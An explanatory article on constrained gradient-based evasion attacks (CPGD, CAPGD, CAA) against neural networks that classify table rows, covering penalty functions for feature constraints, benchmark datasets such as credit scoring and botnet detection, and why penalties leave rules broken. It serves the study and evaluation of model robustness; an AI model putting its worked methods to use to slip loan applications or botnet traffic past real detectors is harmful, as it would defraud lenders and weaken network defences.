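# Constrained projected gradient descent attacks on tabular neural networks: CPGD, CAPGD and CAA

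## Adversarial examples for tabular data and the rules a valid row must obey

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed slightly so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. Research on adversarial examples developed around images, where a change too faint for a person to notice can make a neural network mislabel a picture. Banks, hospitals and network operators mostly work with tables, in which each row describes one loan request, patient or stretch of network traffic. Each column holds a number or a category, which the model takes as a feature. Altering a row to get a more favourable classification is called an evasion attack.

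Constrained projected gradient descent (CPGD), its successor CAPGD and the combined Constrained Adaptive Attack (CAA) are evasion attacks on neural networks that classify table rows. They search for a changed row that the network misclassifies and that could still exist. All three come from a group at the University of Luxembourg. Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues introduced CPGD in *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space*, a 2021 preprint that became a conference paper in 2022. Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy introduced CAPGD and CAA in *Constrained Adaptive Attack* (2024).

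Suppose an applicant asks a lender for 10,000 dollars over 36 months at 1% a month. Amount, rate and term fix the monthly instalment at 332.14 dollars, and the row holds all four numbers along with the applicant's credit history. The lender's network predicts that the applicant will default, so the lender rejects the request. Lowering the amount to 9,500 dollars might reverse the prediction. But the instalment would then be 315.54 dollars, so a row that still shows 332.14 describes an impossible loan, and a simple consistency check would reject it.

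### Projected gradient descent

CPGD starts from projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard attack on image classifiers. Let $x$ be the row, $y$ its correct class and $h(x)$ the model's output. A loss function $l(h(x), y)$ measures how badly the output fits the correct class. It is commonly cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct class. If default is the correct class and the model gives it a probability of 0.8, the loss is 0.22. At a probability of 0.4 the loss is 0.92, and the prediction has flipped if the threshold is one half. Training adjusts the model's weights to lower this loss, while an attack keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the row to raise it.

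The attacker looks for a change $\delta$ that solves

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon} \; l(h(x+\delta),\, y), \qquad \|\delta\|_p = \Big(\sum_i |\delta_i|^p\Big)^{1/p}.$$

The radius $\varepsilon$ is the budget, the largest distance allowed between the original and the changed row. With $p=2$ the distance is the ordinary straight-line one, and with $p=\infty$ it is the largest change to any single feature. (Which norm suits a table of mixed columns, and how large $\varepsilon$ should be, is a separate problem.) PGD approaches the maximum in small steps:

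$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha \,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x l(h(x^t), y))\big).$$

The gradient $\nabla_x l$ gives the rate at which the loss changes as each feature increases. The attack moves every feature by a step $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss. If the result has left the ball of radius $\varepsilon$ around the original row, the projection $\Pi$ brings it back. For $p=\infty$, the projection clips each feature to within $\varepsilon$ of its original value. For $p=2$, it shrinks the whole displacement to length $\varepsilon$. Some versions differ in detail; for example, the 2024 paper writes the step with the gradient itself instead of its sign.

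An older attack, the fast gradient sign method, takes only one such step. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026), a study of how researchers evaluate models with PGD, recounts that the single step underestimated how vulnerable models are in the worst case. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) argued that PGD comes close to the strongest attack that gradients allow, because even many random restarts did not reach significantly different loss values. Their evidence came from image classifiers under a distance limit alone, with no rules tying one input value to another.

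Computing the gradient requires the model's weights, so PGD is a white-box attack. In their 2021 threat model, Simonetto and colleagues also assume that the attacker knows the features and every rule a row must satisfy. An ordinary loan applicant would not know all this. Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) note in *TabularBench*, a benchmark of robust tabular models, that companies often compute some features internally, where outsiders can't see them. The white-box assumption is reasonable for a defender who wants a worst case, but it excludes models without usable gradients, such as random forests.

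### Why a small change can make a row impossible

PGD works well on images because each pixel is a number on a fixed scale and no rule ties its value to its neighbour's. A slightly altered image is still a valid image, so an attacker only needs to clip the values to the scale. But a table row describes something outside the table, and the facts about that thing limit which combinations of values the row can hold.

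The set of allowed changes also has a different shape. For images it is a ball, which has room in every direction and is easy to project onto. Under the instalment rule, any three of the four loan numbers determine the fourth, so the valid rows lie on a curved surface. A gradient step that changes the four numbers independently will almost never land on that surface. Category columns add to the difficulty because their valid values are isolated points.

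In 2021 experiments, Simonetto and colleagues ran unmodified PGD against two neural networks, a credit scorer and a botnet detector. It changed the prediction for 22.20% of the credit rows and 100% of the botnet rows, but none of the changed rows obeyed the rules. In deployment, a rule violation can make the whole attack fail. *TabularBench* describes systems that quarantine a row when a check finds a violation and return a rejection, the outcome the loan applicant was trying to avoid.

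Two rows can also be close in distance but differ in meaning. Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues (2025), in the systematic literature review *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning*, give the example of an applicant whose employment status changes from "employed" to "unemployed". Only one column changes, but the applicant is now a higher risk, so a rejection would be correct.

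### Four kinds of constraint and the valid set

The 2024 paper distinguishes four kinds of feature constraint. Mutability determines which features an attacker can change. Bounds set a feature's lowest and highest values. A feature's type is continuous, whole-number or categorical. Relations link two or more features, as the instalment rule does. All four can be written in one small grammar, which builds constraints from numeric expressions.

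An expression can be a constant, a feature $f$, the value $x_i$ that feature $i$ had in the original row, or two expressions joined by addition, subtraction, multiplication or division. The simplest constraints either compare two expressions, using any comparison sign including equality, or require a feature to take one of a listed set of values. Longer constraints join shorter ones with "and" ($\wedge$) and "or" ($\vee$). Including $x_i$ lets a constraint compare the changed row with the original.

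| Kind | Rule in words | In the grammar |
|---|---|---|
| Mutability | The attacker cannot change feature $i$ | $f_i = x_i$ |
| Bounds | The value lies between $a$ and $b$ | $f \ge a \,\wedge\, f \le b$ |
| Type | The feature is a yes/no flag | $f \in \{0, 1\}$ |
| Relation | The hostname is no longer than the whole web address | $f_1 \le f_2$ |
| Relation | If a web address contains "http", it contains a slash | $f_1 \le 0 \,\vee\, f_2 > 0$ |

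The instalment rule is a more awkward fit. With $I$ the instalment, $L$ the loan amount, $R$ the rate and $T$ the term, it requires

$$I = \frac{L\,R\,(1+R)^T}{(1+R)^T - 1}.$$

The grammar has no power operator, so a rule with $T$ in the exponent has to be written as repeated multiplication for each available value of $T$.

The full list of constraints is $\Omega$, and $x \models \Omega$ means that $x$ satisfies all of them. The valid set is $\mathcal{X}_\Omega = \{x : x \models \Omega\}$. An attack succeeds when the model misclassifies $x+\delta$, the change stays within budget ($\|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon$) and $x+\delta$ lies in $\mathcal{X}_\Omega$. Each construct of the grammar translates into a penalty function that is zero when the rule holds and grows with the violation, and CPGD builds these penalties into PGD. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) uses the same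 definition of constrained attacks to test large pretrained models for tables.

Every row that comes from a real loan or a real patient satisfies $\Omega$ by construction. But people write the rules, so a row can satisfy all of them and still be impossible for a reason nobody wrote down. One alternative is to extract relations from data. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) describes how CaFA, an attack from 2024, takes types and ranges from the feature definitions and mines the relations from the dataset as denial constraints, which are combinations of values that must not occur together. A mined rule may hold only by coincidence in the sample.

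### How many published attacks handle relations

For a systematic review, Dyrmishi and colleagues searched four academic databases in February and March 2025, followed citations, and found 53 studies that propose 61 distinct attacks on tabular models. Of the 53 studies, 44 consider in some form whether the changed rows are feasible. Bounds and types, which the review groups together as structural constraints, appear in 38 studies, mutability in 33, and relations between features in 28. Only 13 studies handle all three.

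Of the 28 studies, 19 enforce relations explicitly, through projection, a constraint solver or penalty terms. Thirteen, including some of those 19, rely on implicit means, mostly a generative model that has learned what rows look like. The count of 28 is generous, because up to 99% of the rows from such generators can violate the constraints, according to a finding by Stoian and colleagues that the review cites.

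These counts seem to conflict with the 2024 paper, which calls CPGD and MOEVA (an evolutionary attack from the same 2021 work) the only published evasion attacks that support feature constraints. The review, whose co-authors include all three people who wrote the 2024 paper, lists others: FENCE from 2019, with public code, and a 2021 attack by Sheatsley and colleagues that pairs PGD with a constraint solver. It is easier to defend the narrower claim that in 2021 few attacks could take an arbitrary list of linear and non-linear rules and run on a new domain without redesign.

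### The four datasets

Nearly all the evidence on CAPGD and CAA comes from four public datasets. The table's percentages are the share of rows in the critical class, the one an attacker wants to escape.

| Dataset | Task | Rows | Features | Critical class | Relation constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LCLD | Credit scoring | 1,220,092 | 28 | Rejected loan (20%) | 10: 3 linear, 7 non-linear |
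| URL | Phishing detection | 11,430 | 63 | Phishing (50%) | 14: 7 linear, 7 if-then |
| CTU-13 | Botnet detection | 198,128 | 756 | Botnet (0.7%) | 360: 326 linear, 34 non-linear |
| WiDS | Intensive-care survival | 91,713 | 186 | Non-survival (8.6%) | 30 linear |

LCLD derives from the records of Lending Club, an American loan company, and the loan request in the running example belongs to this dataset. Lending Club had accepted every loan in the data, so the critical class, called "rejected", consists of loans that borrowers failed to repay. One-hot encoding, which replaces a category column with one yes/no column per category, expands the 28 features to 47. The attacker cannot change 19 of them, because Lending Club controls them. The bounds are the minimum and maximum values in the training data.

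The features in the URL dataset are counts of characters and substrings in a web address, or values from outside services, such as page rank. CTU-13 summarises traffic from a Czech university network by port. An attacker can change 432 of its 756 features but cannot reduce the number of connections, and no packet may exceed 1,500 bytes. WiDS, from a 2020 data-science competition, holds medical measurements of intensive-care patients. Of the four datasets, it fits the scenario of a self-interested attacker least well.

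The constraint counts vary slightly between papers. The table follows the dataset descriptions in the 2021 and 2024 papers, but the main text of the 2024 paper describes all the URL and CTU-13 constraints as linear, and the summary table in *TabularBench* lists 9 constraints for LCLD and 31 for WiDS. *Constraint-Guided Prediction Refinement via Deterministic Diffusion Trajectories* (2025), which tests a different attack on *TabularBench*'s version of LCLD, sums the violations of only six relations. Totals of broken rules are therefore not comparable across papers. When Simonetto and colleagues looked for public, real-world, two-class datasets with known relations between features, they found only these four and a malware set with 24,222 features.

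### Robust accuracy

The 2024 papers score a model by its robust accuracy under attack. The procedure begins with test rows of the critical class only, since nobody gains by having a good loan refused. Rows that the model already misclassifies are left as they are and count as errors. The attack then runs on the rest, and a result counts against the model only if it is misclassified, valid and within budget. With $N$ critical-class rows, $n_c$ classified correctly at the start and $n_a$ successfully attacked,

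$$\text{robust accuracy} = \frac{n_c - n_a}{N}.$$

If a network flags 695 of 1,000 loans that went bad, and an attack finds valid changes that get 100 of those 695 accepted, robust accuracy is 59.5%. If the attack also fools the network on another 300, but only by breaking a rule, those rows revert to their original values and count as correct classifications, so the score does not fall to 29.5%. Robust accuracy cannot exceed the model's accuracy before the attack, here 69.5%. Plain PGD in the 2021 experiments would have left both networks at their original accuracy.

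AURORA, an evaluation tool from *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (Silva, Maia and colleagues, 2026), gives implausible results less weight instead of none. Its validity check covers the encoding of categories but not relations such as the instalment rule. As the paper describes it, an invalid row receives the extra penalty only if it has also moved beyond a distance threshold. The all-or-nothing rule is closer to what happens when an attacker faces a consistency check.

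The 2021 paper instead reports success rates as a percentage of the rows attacked. If a model has accuracy $a$ on the critical class and an attack succeeds on a share $s$ of the rows the model classified correctly, its robust accuracy is $a(1-s)$. Success rate and robust accuracy add up to 100% only when the model made no mistakes on that class before the attack.

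## CPGD: adding broken rules to the loss as a penalty

In 2021, Simonetto and colleagues tried correcting PGD's changed rows after the attack, since they broke the rules. They passed PGD's output to Gurobi, a mathematical solver, which searched within the budget for a nearby row that obeyed every constraint. On the botnet detector, the solver always found a valid row, but the network classified them all correctly. On the credit scorer, it found a valid row in only 2.43% of cases, and none of those fooled the network either. Correcting the rows apparently undid the changes that had fooled the network.

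To steer the search toward valid rows, CPGD measures at every step how far the row is from obeying the rules, subtracts that amount from the classification loss, and follows the gradient of the difference.

### From constraints to penalties

One rule in the credit data is that a person's open accounts cannot outnumber their total accounts. A row with 12 open accounts and 10 in total gets a penalty of $\max(0, 12-10) = 2$. With 8 open accounts, the difference is $-2$, so the penalty is zero. Without the maximum, the attack could raise its score by pushing open accounts further below the total, which would not make the row any more valid.

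Each construct of the constraint grammar has its own translation:

| Constraint | Penalty | Example of a violation | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\psi_1 \le \psi_2$ | $\max(0,\, \psi_1 - \psi_2)$ | 12 open accounts, 10 in total | 2 |
| $\psi_1 < \psi_2$ | $\max(0,\, \psi_1 - \psi_2 + \tau)$ | Two values that must differ are both 10 | $\tau$ |
| $\psi_1 = \psi_2$ | $\lvert \psi_1 - \psi_2 \rvert$ | Instalment of 332.14 where the formula gives 315.54 | 16.60 |
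| $\psi \in \{\psi_1, \dots, \psi_k\}$ | $\min_i \lvert \psi - \psi_i \rvert$ | Term of 48 months where only 36 and 60 exist | 12 |
| $\omega_1 \wedge \omega_2$ | sum of the two penalties | The account and term violations together | 14 |
| $\omega_1 \vee \omega_2$ | smaller of the two penalties | Web address with one "http" and no slash | $\tau$ |

Summing the penalties works for "and" because they are never negative, so the sum is zero only if each penalty is zero. For "or", one satisfied alternative is enough, so CPGD takes the minimum. In the web-address example, the rule allows either no "http" or at least one slash. The first alternative has a penalty of 1 and the second has a penalty of $\tau$, so the rule's penalty is $\tau$.

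The margin $\tau$ is a tiny positive number. Without it, two equal values would get a penalty of zero even though a strict inequality forbids them. It also adds a small penalty to valid rows that lie within $\tau$ of the limit.

The grammar also allows $\ne$, but the table has no entry for it. One can rewrite $a \ne b$ as "$a < b$ or $a > b$", which gives a penalty of $\tau$ when the two are equal. Set membership is also redundant, since "the term is 36 or 60" can be written as two equalities joined by "or", which yields the same minimum. Simonetto's 2024 doctoral thesis omits set membership from both the grammar and the table. The TabularBench documentation also joins equalities with "or", adding a 48-month term to the credit data as a third equality.

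The penalties are also used to check validity. *Constrained Adaptive Attacks* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and colleagues, 2023) counts a constraint as satisfied only if its penalty is exactly zero. With equality constraints, rounding can make a genuine row fail this check. To four decimals, the instalment on the 10,000-dollar loan is 332.1431 dollars, so a genuine row that records 332.14 has a penalty of 0.0031. The equality constraint in TabularBench takes a tolerance, which can allow for this rounding.

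### The objective

CPGD looks for the change $\delta$ that solves

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon} \;\Big\{ l(h(x+\delta),\, y) \;-\; \sum_{\omega \in \Omega} \mathrm{penalty}(x+\delta,\, \omega) \Big\}.$$

The first term is PGD's objective. Every penalty has weight one, so one unit of violation offsets one unit of classification loss. The sum adds penalties measured in accounts, months and dollars, so its effect depends on the units used for each.

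The network predicts the loan's default with probability 0.8, which gives a loss of 0.22. Suppose a change to the row lowers that probability to 0.4 and raises the loss to 0.92, but leaves 12 open accounts when there are only 10 accounts in total. Counted in accounts, the penalty is 2 and the objective is $0.92 - 2 = -1.08$, below the unchanged row's 0.22. The 2021 formulation assumes, for simplicity, that every feature lies between 0 and 1. If dividing both account columns by 100 achieves this, the penalty becomes 0.02 and the objective 0.90. The impossible row now has a higher objective than the unchanged row, though only the scale of the columns is different.

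So the objective discourages broken rules without forbidding them. The later paper *Augmented Tabular Adversarial Evasion Attacks with Constraint Satisfaction Guarantees* (Alhussien, Agrawal and Aleroud, 2025) aims to guarantee that the rules are satisfied.

### One update

Write $\Omega_c$ for the constraints whose penalties the attack differentiates. The 2021 update rule is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\Big(R\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_x l(h(x^t), y) - \textstyle\sum_{\omega \in \Omega_c} \nabla_x \mathrm{penalty}(x^t, \omega)\big)\big)\Big), \qquad x^0 = x.$$

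As in PGD, $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi$ brings the row back within the budget. The repair function $R$ recalculates features so that certain constraints hold again.

In their 2023 preprint, Simonetto and colleagues define $\mathrm{sgn}$ for the L2 norm as the gradient divided by its own length, $\mathrm{sgn}(v) = v / \|v\|_2$. Each step then has length $\alpha$ before repair and projection, and features with a larger gradient move further. The symbol is misleading because an ordinary sign function would move each feature by the same amount, up or down. The step size $\alpha$ shrinks on a fixed schedule.

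The search starts from the original row, where every penalty is zero, so the first step is essentially a plain PGD step. A penalty begins to push back only after the row has broken its rule. Suppose earlier steps have produced the row with 12 open accounts and 10 in total, and that the classification loss has a gradient of 0.3 for open accounts and $-0.1$ for total accounts. PGD would raise the first and lower the second, which makes the violation worse. The gradient of the penalty is $(1, -1)$, and subtracting it gives

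$$(0.3,\, -0.1) - (1,\, -1) = (-0.7,\, 0.9).$$

This vector has length 1.14. Dividing by it and taking a step of one account gives a move of $-0.61$ in open accounts and $+0.79$ in total accounts. The row now has 11.39 and 10.79, and its penalty has dropped from 2 to 0.60. The classification loss has also fallen, by about 0.26, so the step has traded some progress towards misclassification for a smaller violation. (Accounts come in whole numbers, and rounding is another job for the repair function.)

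A larger violation of this rule lowers the objective more, but it does not change the penalty's gradient. The gradient is $(1, -1)$ whether the excess is two accounts or a hundredth of an account, and it is zero once the excess is gone. The penalty for every other linear inequality in the table also has a constant gradient while the rule is broken and a zero gradient once it is satisfied.

The other kinds of constraint need no penalty. For features that the attacker cannot change, CPGD masks the gradient by setting their entries to zero. This keeps $f_i = x_i$ exactly, with no trade-off against the classification loss. In the 2023 version, the projection handles bounds by clipping each feature to its allowed range, and it also enforces the budget.

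Masking changes how a relation behaves. If the lender controls the total number of accounts, the rule becomes an upper limit on open accounts, the only number the attack can change to satisfy it. In the example, masking reduces the combined gradient to $(-0.7, 0)$. In 2021, Simonetto and colleagues computed the gradient over the changeable features only, so the whole step goes to open accounts, which fall to 11. Their 2023 description applies the mask after normalising the gradient. Taken literally, it would lower open accounts only to 11.39, because part of the step's length goes to the discarded entry.

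### The convex restriction

The 2021 update differentiates only the convex penalties. A function is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never runs below the graph. Every local minimum of a convex function is also a global minimum, so small downhill steps lead towards the lowest value from any starting point. The original row satisfies every constraint, so the lowest value of the summed penalties is zero. If the attack followed convex penalties alone, with suitable step sizes, it would end at a row that satisfies all of their constraints.

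Penalties for linear inequalities and equalities are convex, as are their sums. The minimum in the "or" entry generally makes the penalty nonconvex, and the gradient comes from whichever alternative currently has the smallest penalty. For example, the penalty for the loan term is zero at 36 and 60 months but 12 at 48 months. Gradient steps on the penalty move a term of 47 months toward 36 and a term of 49 months toward 60, even if the network would accept only the other term.

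Multiplying features together usually makes the penalty non-convex too. A 36-month loan of 10,000 dollars at 1% a month has an instalment of 332.14 dollars, and one of 20,000 dollars at 2% has an instalment of 784.66. Both rows are valid, so their penalty is zero. The row halfway between them has a loan of 15,000 dollars, a rate of 1.5% and an instalment of 558.40. The correct instalment for that loan is 542.29, so the penalty at the midpoint is 16.11. A convex penalty that is zero at both ends would also be zero at the midpoint.

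Simonetto and colleagues call this non-convexity the main difficulty in solving their objective. They therefore keep only the convex penalties in the gradient and leave the other constraints to the repair function, which corrects them at each step. The penalty part of the objective is then convex, but the network's loss is not, so the search can still get stuck in a poor local solution. Computing a gradient also doesn't require convexity. The penalty for the instalment has a usable slope almost everywhere, and following it would reduce the violation locally.

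It is also unclear how strictly the original experiments applied the restriction to convex penalties. The introduction to the 2021 paper instead divides the constraints by whether they are differentiable. The two tests can disagree, since the instalment penalty is differentiable almost everywhere but not convex, while $\max(0, a-b)$ is convex but not differentiable at $a=b$. The same paper attributes CPGD's failure to find any valid adversarial example on the botnet data to the 360 constraints, each of which adds a term that the attack differentiates. But 34 of those constraints are non-linear, so either all 34 have convex penalties or the attack differentiated some that the restriction excludes.

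The restriction later disappears from the formulas. When Simonetto and colleagues restate CPGD in 2024, they translate each constraint into a differentiable function and subtract the sum over all of $\Omega$, without mentioning convexity. The order of repair and projection also varies. The 2021 equation and Simonetto's thesis repair the row and then project it, while the 2023 preprint and the 2024 paper project first. In either order, the second operation can undo the first. "CPGD" therefore refers to at least two slightly different algorithms, and a reimplementation of the 2021 equation may not match the attack that later papers use as a baseline.

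### What the attacker must know

To apply the update rule, an attacker needs the model's weights (as for PGD), the correct class of the row, a list of the features they can change (for the mask) and the bounds of those features (for the clipping). The bounds in the credit data come from the training set, so an attacker who follows the experiments exactly also needs that data, or at least each feature's minimum and maximum.

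To compute the penalties, the attacker needs every relation as an explicit formula. Seeing the lender's system reject a row is not enough, because a rejection doesn't show which feature to change or in which direction. An attacker who can list the constraints can derive the penalties from them automatically.

An attacker may well have the weights without the rules, for example if only the model file leaks. In their 2023 preprint, Simonetto and colleagues define ten scenarios in five pairs. The two scenarios in each pair differ only in whether the attacker knows the relations between features and the system's other constraints. In the pair with full access to the model, they assume that an attacker who has the dataset knows the types and bounds of the features even without knowing the relations. Without the relations, the sum of penalties is empty, and CPGD reduces to PGD with clipping and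 rounding.

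## Why penalties leave many rules broken

CPGD finds few valid adversarial examples even when the attacker knows every relation. In 2021, Simonetto and colleagues compared it with plain PGD, PGD followed by the Gurobi solver, and MOEVA, their gradient-free evolutionary attack. They attacked a credit scorer and a botnet detector, both small neural networks with three hidden layers. The attacks started from 4,000 random LCLD rows of the critical class for the credit scorer, and from all 389 test rows that the botnet detector had flagged as botnet traffic. The L2 budget was 0.2 for credit and 4 for botnets. CPGD took 1,000 steps per row, while MOEVA ran for 100 generations on the credit data and 1,000 on the botnet data.

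| Attack | Dataset | Misclassified (%) | Valid and within budget (%) | Both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | LCLD | 22.20 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| PGD | CTU-13 | 100.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| PGD + solver | LCLD | 0.00 | 2.43 | 0.00 |
| PGD + solver | CTU-13 | 0.00 | 100.00 | 0.00 |
| CPGD | LCLD | 22.03 | 61.68 | 9.85 |
| CPGD | CTU-13 | 17.57 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| MOEVA | LCLD | 99.90 | 100.00 | 97.48 |
| MOEVA | CTU-13 | 100.00 | 100.00 | 100.00 |

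On LCLD, CPGD raised the share of valid rows from zero to 61.68%, but only 9.85% of rows were both valid and misclassified. If validity and misclassification were independent, the figure would have been 13.6%. About 45% of the rows that fooled the network were valid, compared with 66% of the rows that did not, so the changes that misled the network also tended to break rules.

Broken rules explain only part of the gap to MOEVA. CPGD fooled the network on 22.03% of the rows, so it could not have scored higher than that even if all of those rows had been valid. Plain PGD, which has no penalties to slow it down, did no better. MOEVA found valid adversarial examples for 97.48% of the same rows within the same budget, so both gradient attacks missed solutions that existed. More steps hardly helped CPGD, which succeeded on 8.88% of the rows with 500 steps, 9.85% with 1,000 and 10.75% with 2,000.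 Raising the perturbation budget above 0.1 brought no further gain.

On the botnet data, the penalties cut the misclassification rate from 100% to 17.57% but made no rows valid. There were still no valid rows at 500 and 2,000 steps.

Not every attack that corrects rows afterwards fails as the solver did. In an earlier study of network-intrusion and phishing data, *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints*, Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues (2021) found that up to 82% of PGD's adversarial examples broke rules. In one domain, correcting those examples to follow the rules restored 34% of the model's accuracy. They concluded that models in constrained domains are inherently harder to attack.

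In *CaFA*, Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues (2025) dispute this. Their attack scales each step to the feature's range and keeps categories valid throughout. A solver then changes as few features as it can to satisfy the rules. On phishing data, 77.7% of rows were both valid and misclassified before the solver ran, compared with 87.6% afterwards. However, these rules were loose. Rules mined the same way from bank-marketing data caught only 7.9% of deliberately planted violations. When the researchers tightened a different kind of mined rule on the bank data, the attack's success fell from about 78% to about 30%.

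### A weight that is too small

The next example is an illustration with invented numbers. A rule requires two features, $a$ and $b$, to be equal. The attack's gain rises by 3 for every unit of $b$ and does not depend on $a$. Starting from a valid point, the attack may move an L2 distance of at most 0.5. With a penalty weight of $\lambda$, it maximises

$$3b - \lambda\,|b - a|.$$

Let $u$ and $v$ be the changes in $a$ and $b$. Where $v > u$, the objective grows by $\lambda u + (3-\lambda)v$, a linear function whose gradient is $(\lambda,\, 3-\lambda)$. A linear function on a disc is largest at the edge, in the direction of its gradient.

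With $\lambda = 1$ the direction is $(1, 2)$, so the best point is $u = 0.22$, $v = 0.45$. This point breaks the rule by about 0.22 but raises the objective by 1.12, while the best valid point, $u = v = 0.35$, raises it by only 1.06. An attack that solved this problem perfectly would therefore return an invalid row. Raising $\lambda$ turns the direction towards the line $u = v$. The direction reaches that line at $\lambda = 1.5$, and from there on the best point obeys the rule.

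The threshold depends on how steep the gain is. If the gain rose by 30 per unit of $b$, the weight would have to be at least 15. CPGD's weight of one stays the same for every network and row. (A squared penalty, $\lambda(b-a)^2$, would be worse, because it is flat where the rule holds and so leaves some violation at every finite weight.)

With cross-entropy loss, the penalty weight needed to enforce a rule also rises as the attack succeeds. If a network gives the correct class a probability $p$ through the usual logistic output, the gradient of the loss is proportional to $1-p$. When the correct class is default, this factor is 0.2 if the network gives default a probability of 0.8, and 0.6 once that probability has fallen to 0.4. If the rest of the network's slope stays the same, the weight must then be three times as large to enforce the same rule. This fits the LCLD result that misclassified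 rows were less often valid, but the experiment did not vary the weight, so it cannot confirm this explanation.

Most of the evidence on the best penalty weight comes from images. *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks* (Rony, Granger and colleagues, 2020) cites a finding that the best weight varies by orders of magnitude between inputs and between models. The penalty in those attacks enforces misclassification, not rules between features.

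Ben-Tov and colleagues tuned the attacks they compared to maximise the rate of valid, misclassified rows. They ran CPGD's official code with a penalty weight of 0.1, and CaFA still beat it on all three of their tabular datasets. Their weight is a tenth of the original, so raising the weight is not a general fix. Their rules and feature scales also differed from the original's, and both change the effect of a given weight.

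### Steps that miss an equality

A large enough penalty weight makes the best point valid, but the attack also has to reach that point. It starts from a valid row, where $a = b$. The penalty $|b-a|$ has a corner there, so it has no single slope, and gradient software commonly returns zero. The first step then depends only on the gain. If the step size is $\eta$, $b$ rises by $\eta$ while $a$ stays the same, and the row breaks the rule by $\eta$.

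With $\lambda = 2$, which is above the threshold, and every step still of length $\eta$, the gradient is $(2, 1)$ while $b$ is above $a$, and each step reduces the violation by $0.45\eta$. The violation is $0.55\eta$ after the second step and $0.11\eta$ after the third. The fourth step overshoots, leaving $b$ below $a$ by $0.34\eta$. There the gradient is $(-2, 5)$, so the fifth step overshoots in the other direction and leaves a violation of $0.96\eta$. The attack keeps crossing the valid line without landing on it.

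Projection onto the L2 ball shrinks both changes by the same factor, which makes the violation smaller but not zero. CPGD's decreasing step sizes have a similar effect. The row would still fail a strict validity check, so the repair function sets $a$ equal to $b$ to remove the violation.

Penalties handle inequalities more easily than equalities. A whole region of rows satisfies "open accounts are at most total accounts", so a step that overshoots the boundary from the invalid side still satisfies the constraint. Penalties can therefore work better on a table with only inequality constraints than on one with a single formula that fixes a feature exactly.

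### Hundreds of rules at once

Simonetto and colleagues attribute CPGD's failure on CTU-13 to the dataset's 360 constraints. They argue that the penalties contribute "diverse, non-co-linear, or even opposed gradients", and point to similar findings in models that predict several labels or perform several tasks.

Gradients can oppose each other. For example, two rules might require $a \le b$ and $b \le c$ when the attack has reached $a = 6$, $b = 5$, $c = 4$. Raising $b$ lowers the first penalty but raises the second by the same amount, so the combined penalty gradient for $b$ is zero, and the penalties only push $a$ down and $c$ up. If the classification loss favours a high $a$ and a low $c$, its gradient opposes both of these moves.

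But opposed gradients can't fully explain why linear rules stay broken. In the example, lowering $a$ to 5 and raising $c$ to 5 satisfies both constraints without moving $b$. Linear penalties are convex, so following them alone would eventually lead back to a valid row. The conflict slows the attack, but it can keep the attack from reaching a valid row only when combined with the classification loss, a limited number of shrinking steps, or non-convex penalties, which the 34 non-linear rules may have introduced.

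When an attack breaks many rules, their penalties can also outweigh the classification loss. Suppose it has broken 100 rules whose penalties have gradients of length 1 at right angles to one another. The sum of these gradients has length 10. If the loss gradient has length 0.3, it is only about 3% as long and has little effect on the direction of the next step. This would explain why the penalties reduced misclassification on CTU-13 from 100% to 17.57%. Raising the penalties' common weight would shrink the loss's share further, and lowering it would leave more rules broken.

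On CTU-13, all 360 rules must hold at the same time. If the ten LCLD relations held independently and equally often, each would have to hold about 95.3% of the time for 61.68% of the rows to satisfy all ten. If 360 relations held independently at that rate, only about three rows in 100 million would satisfy all of them, so we would expect none from an attack on 389 rows. This is a rough calculation, since real rules are not independent (one bad value can break many of them) and the two datasets have different kinds of rules. Still, a result of zero on CTU-13 does not require its gradients to conflict unusually strongly, because a method that satisfies each rule fairly often can fail when there are hundreds of them.

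### Penalties in different units

One CTU-13 rule limits packets to 1,500 bytes. When the rule is written as "bytes are at most 1,500 times packets", its penalty changes by 1 for each byte and by 1,500 for each packet. Under another rule, connections to one port cannot outnumber all connections, and the penalty changes by 1 for each connection in either count. The gradients of the two penalties have lengths of about 1,500 and 1.41.

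If a row breaks both rules and CPGD divides the combined gradient by its length, less than a thousandth of the step goes toward fixing the connection rule. The attack therefore makes little progress on that rule until the packet rule holds, and progress stalls again if later steps break the packet rule. If the step size shrinks quickly, the attack may never fix the connection rule.

Scaling all features from 0 to 1 doesn't make the penalties comparable. The packet rule holds for the original byte and packet counts, so an implementation must either convert the row back to its original units or rewrite the rule with new coefficients. Either way, the strength of the penalty depends on the ranges of the two features in the training data, which are unrelated to the rule's importance. Dividing each penalty by its typical size would help, but it would require choosing a scale for every rule.

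### Flat and misleading gradients

Some penalties have gradients that point in the wrong direction or are zero. For example, one rule requires a web address with "http" to contain a slash. If the changed row has one "http" and 0.001 slashes, the penalty and its gradient are both zero, because 0.001 is greater than zero. But slashes come in whole numbers, and the 2023 version of the attack by Simonetto and colleagues rounds such features back towards the original value. If the original address had no slash, rounding gives zero slashes and the row breaks the rule, even though the penalty was zero before rounding.

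Rounding can also stop the attack from changing a feature. Suppose the number of open accounts ranges from 0 to 100 and is scaled to between 0 and 1, so that one account is 0.01. A step of 0.002 then raises the count by a fifth of an account. If the attack rounds to the nearest whole number after every step, the count never changes.

"Or" rules can also mislead the search. If a loan term must be 36 or 60 months, the penalty pushes a 47-month term toward 36, even if only 60 would fool the network. It pushes toward 60 only once the term has passed 48 months.

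Simonetto and colleagues built a defence that uses flat gradients. They paired important features and gave the network an extra yes/no flag for each pair, which is 1 when exactly one of the two features is at or above its training average. A new rule requires the flag to stay consistent with the pair. After they retrained the credit scorer with these flags, CPGD's success rate fell from 9.85% to zero and MOEVA's from 97.48% to 80.43%.

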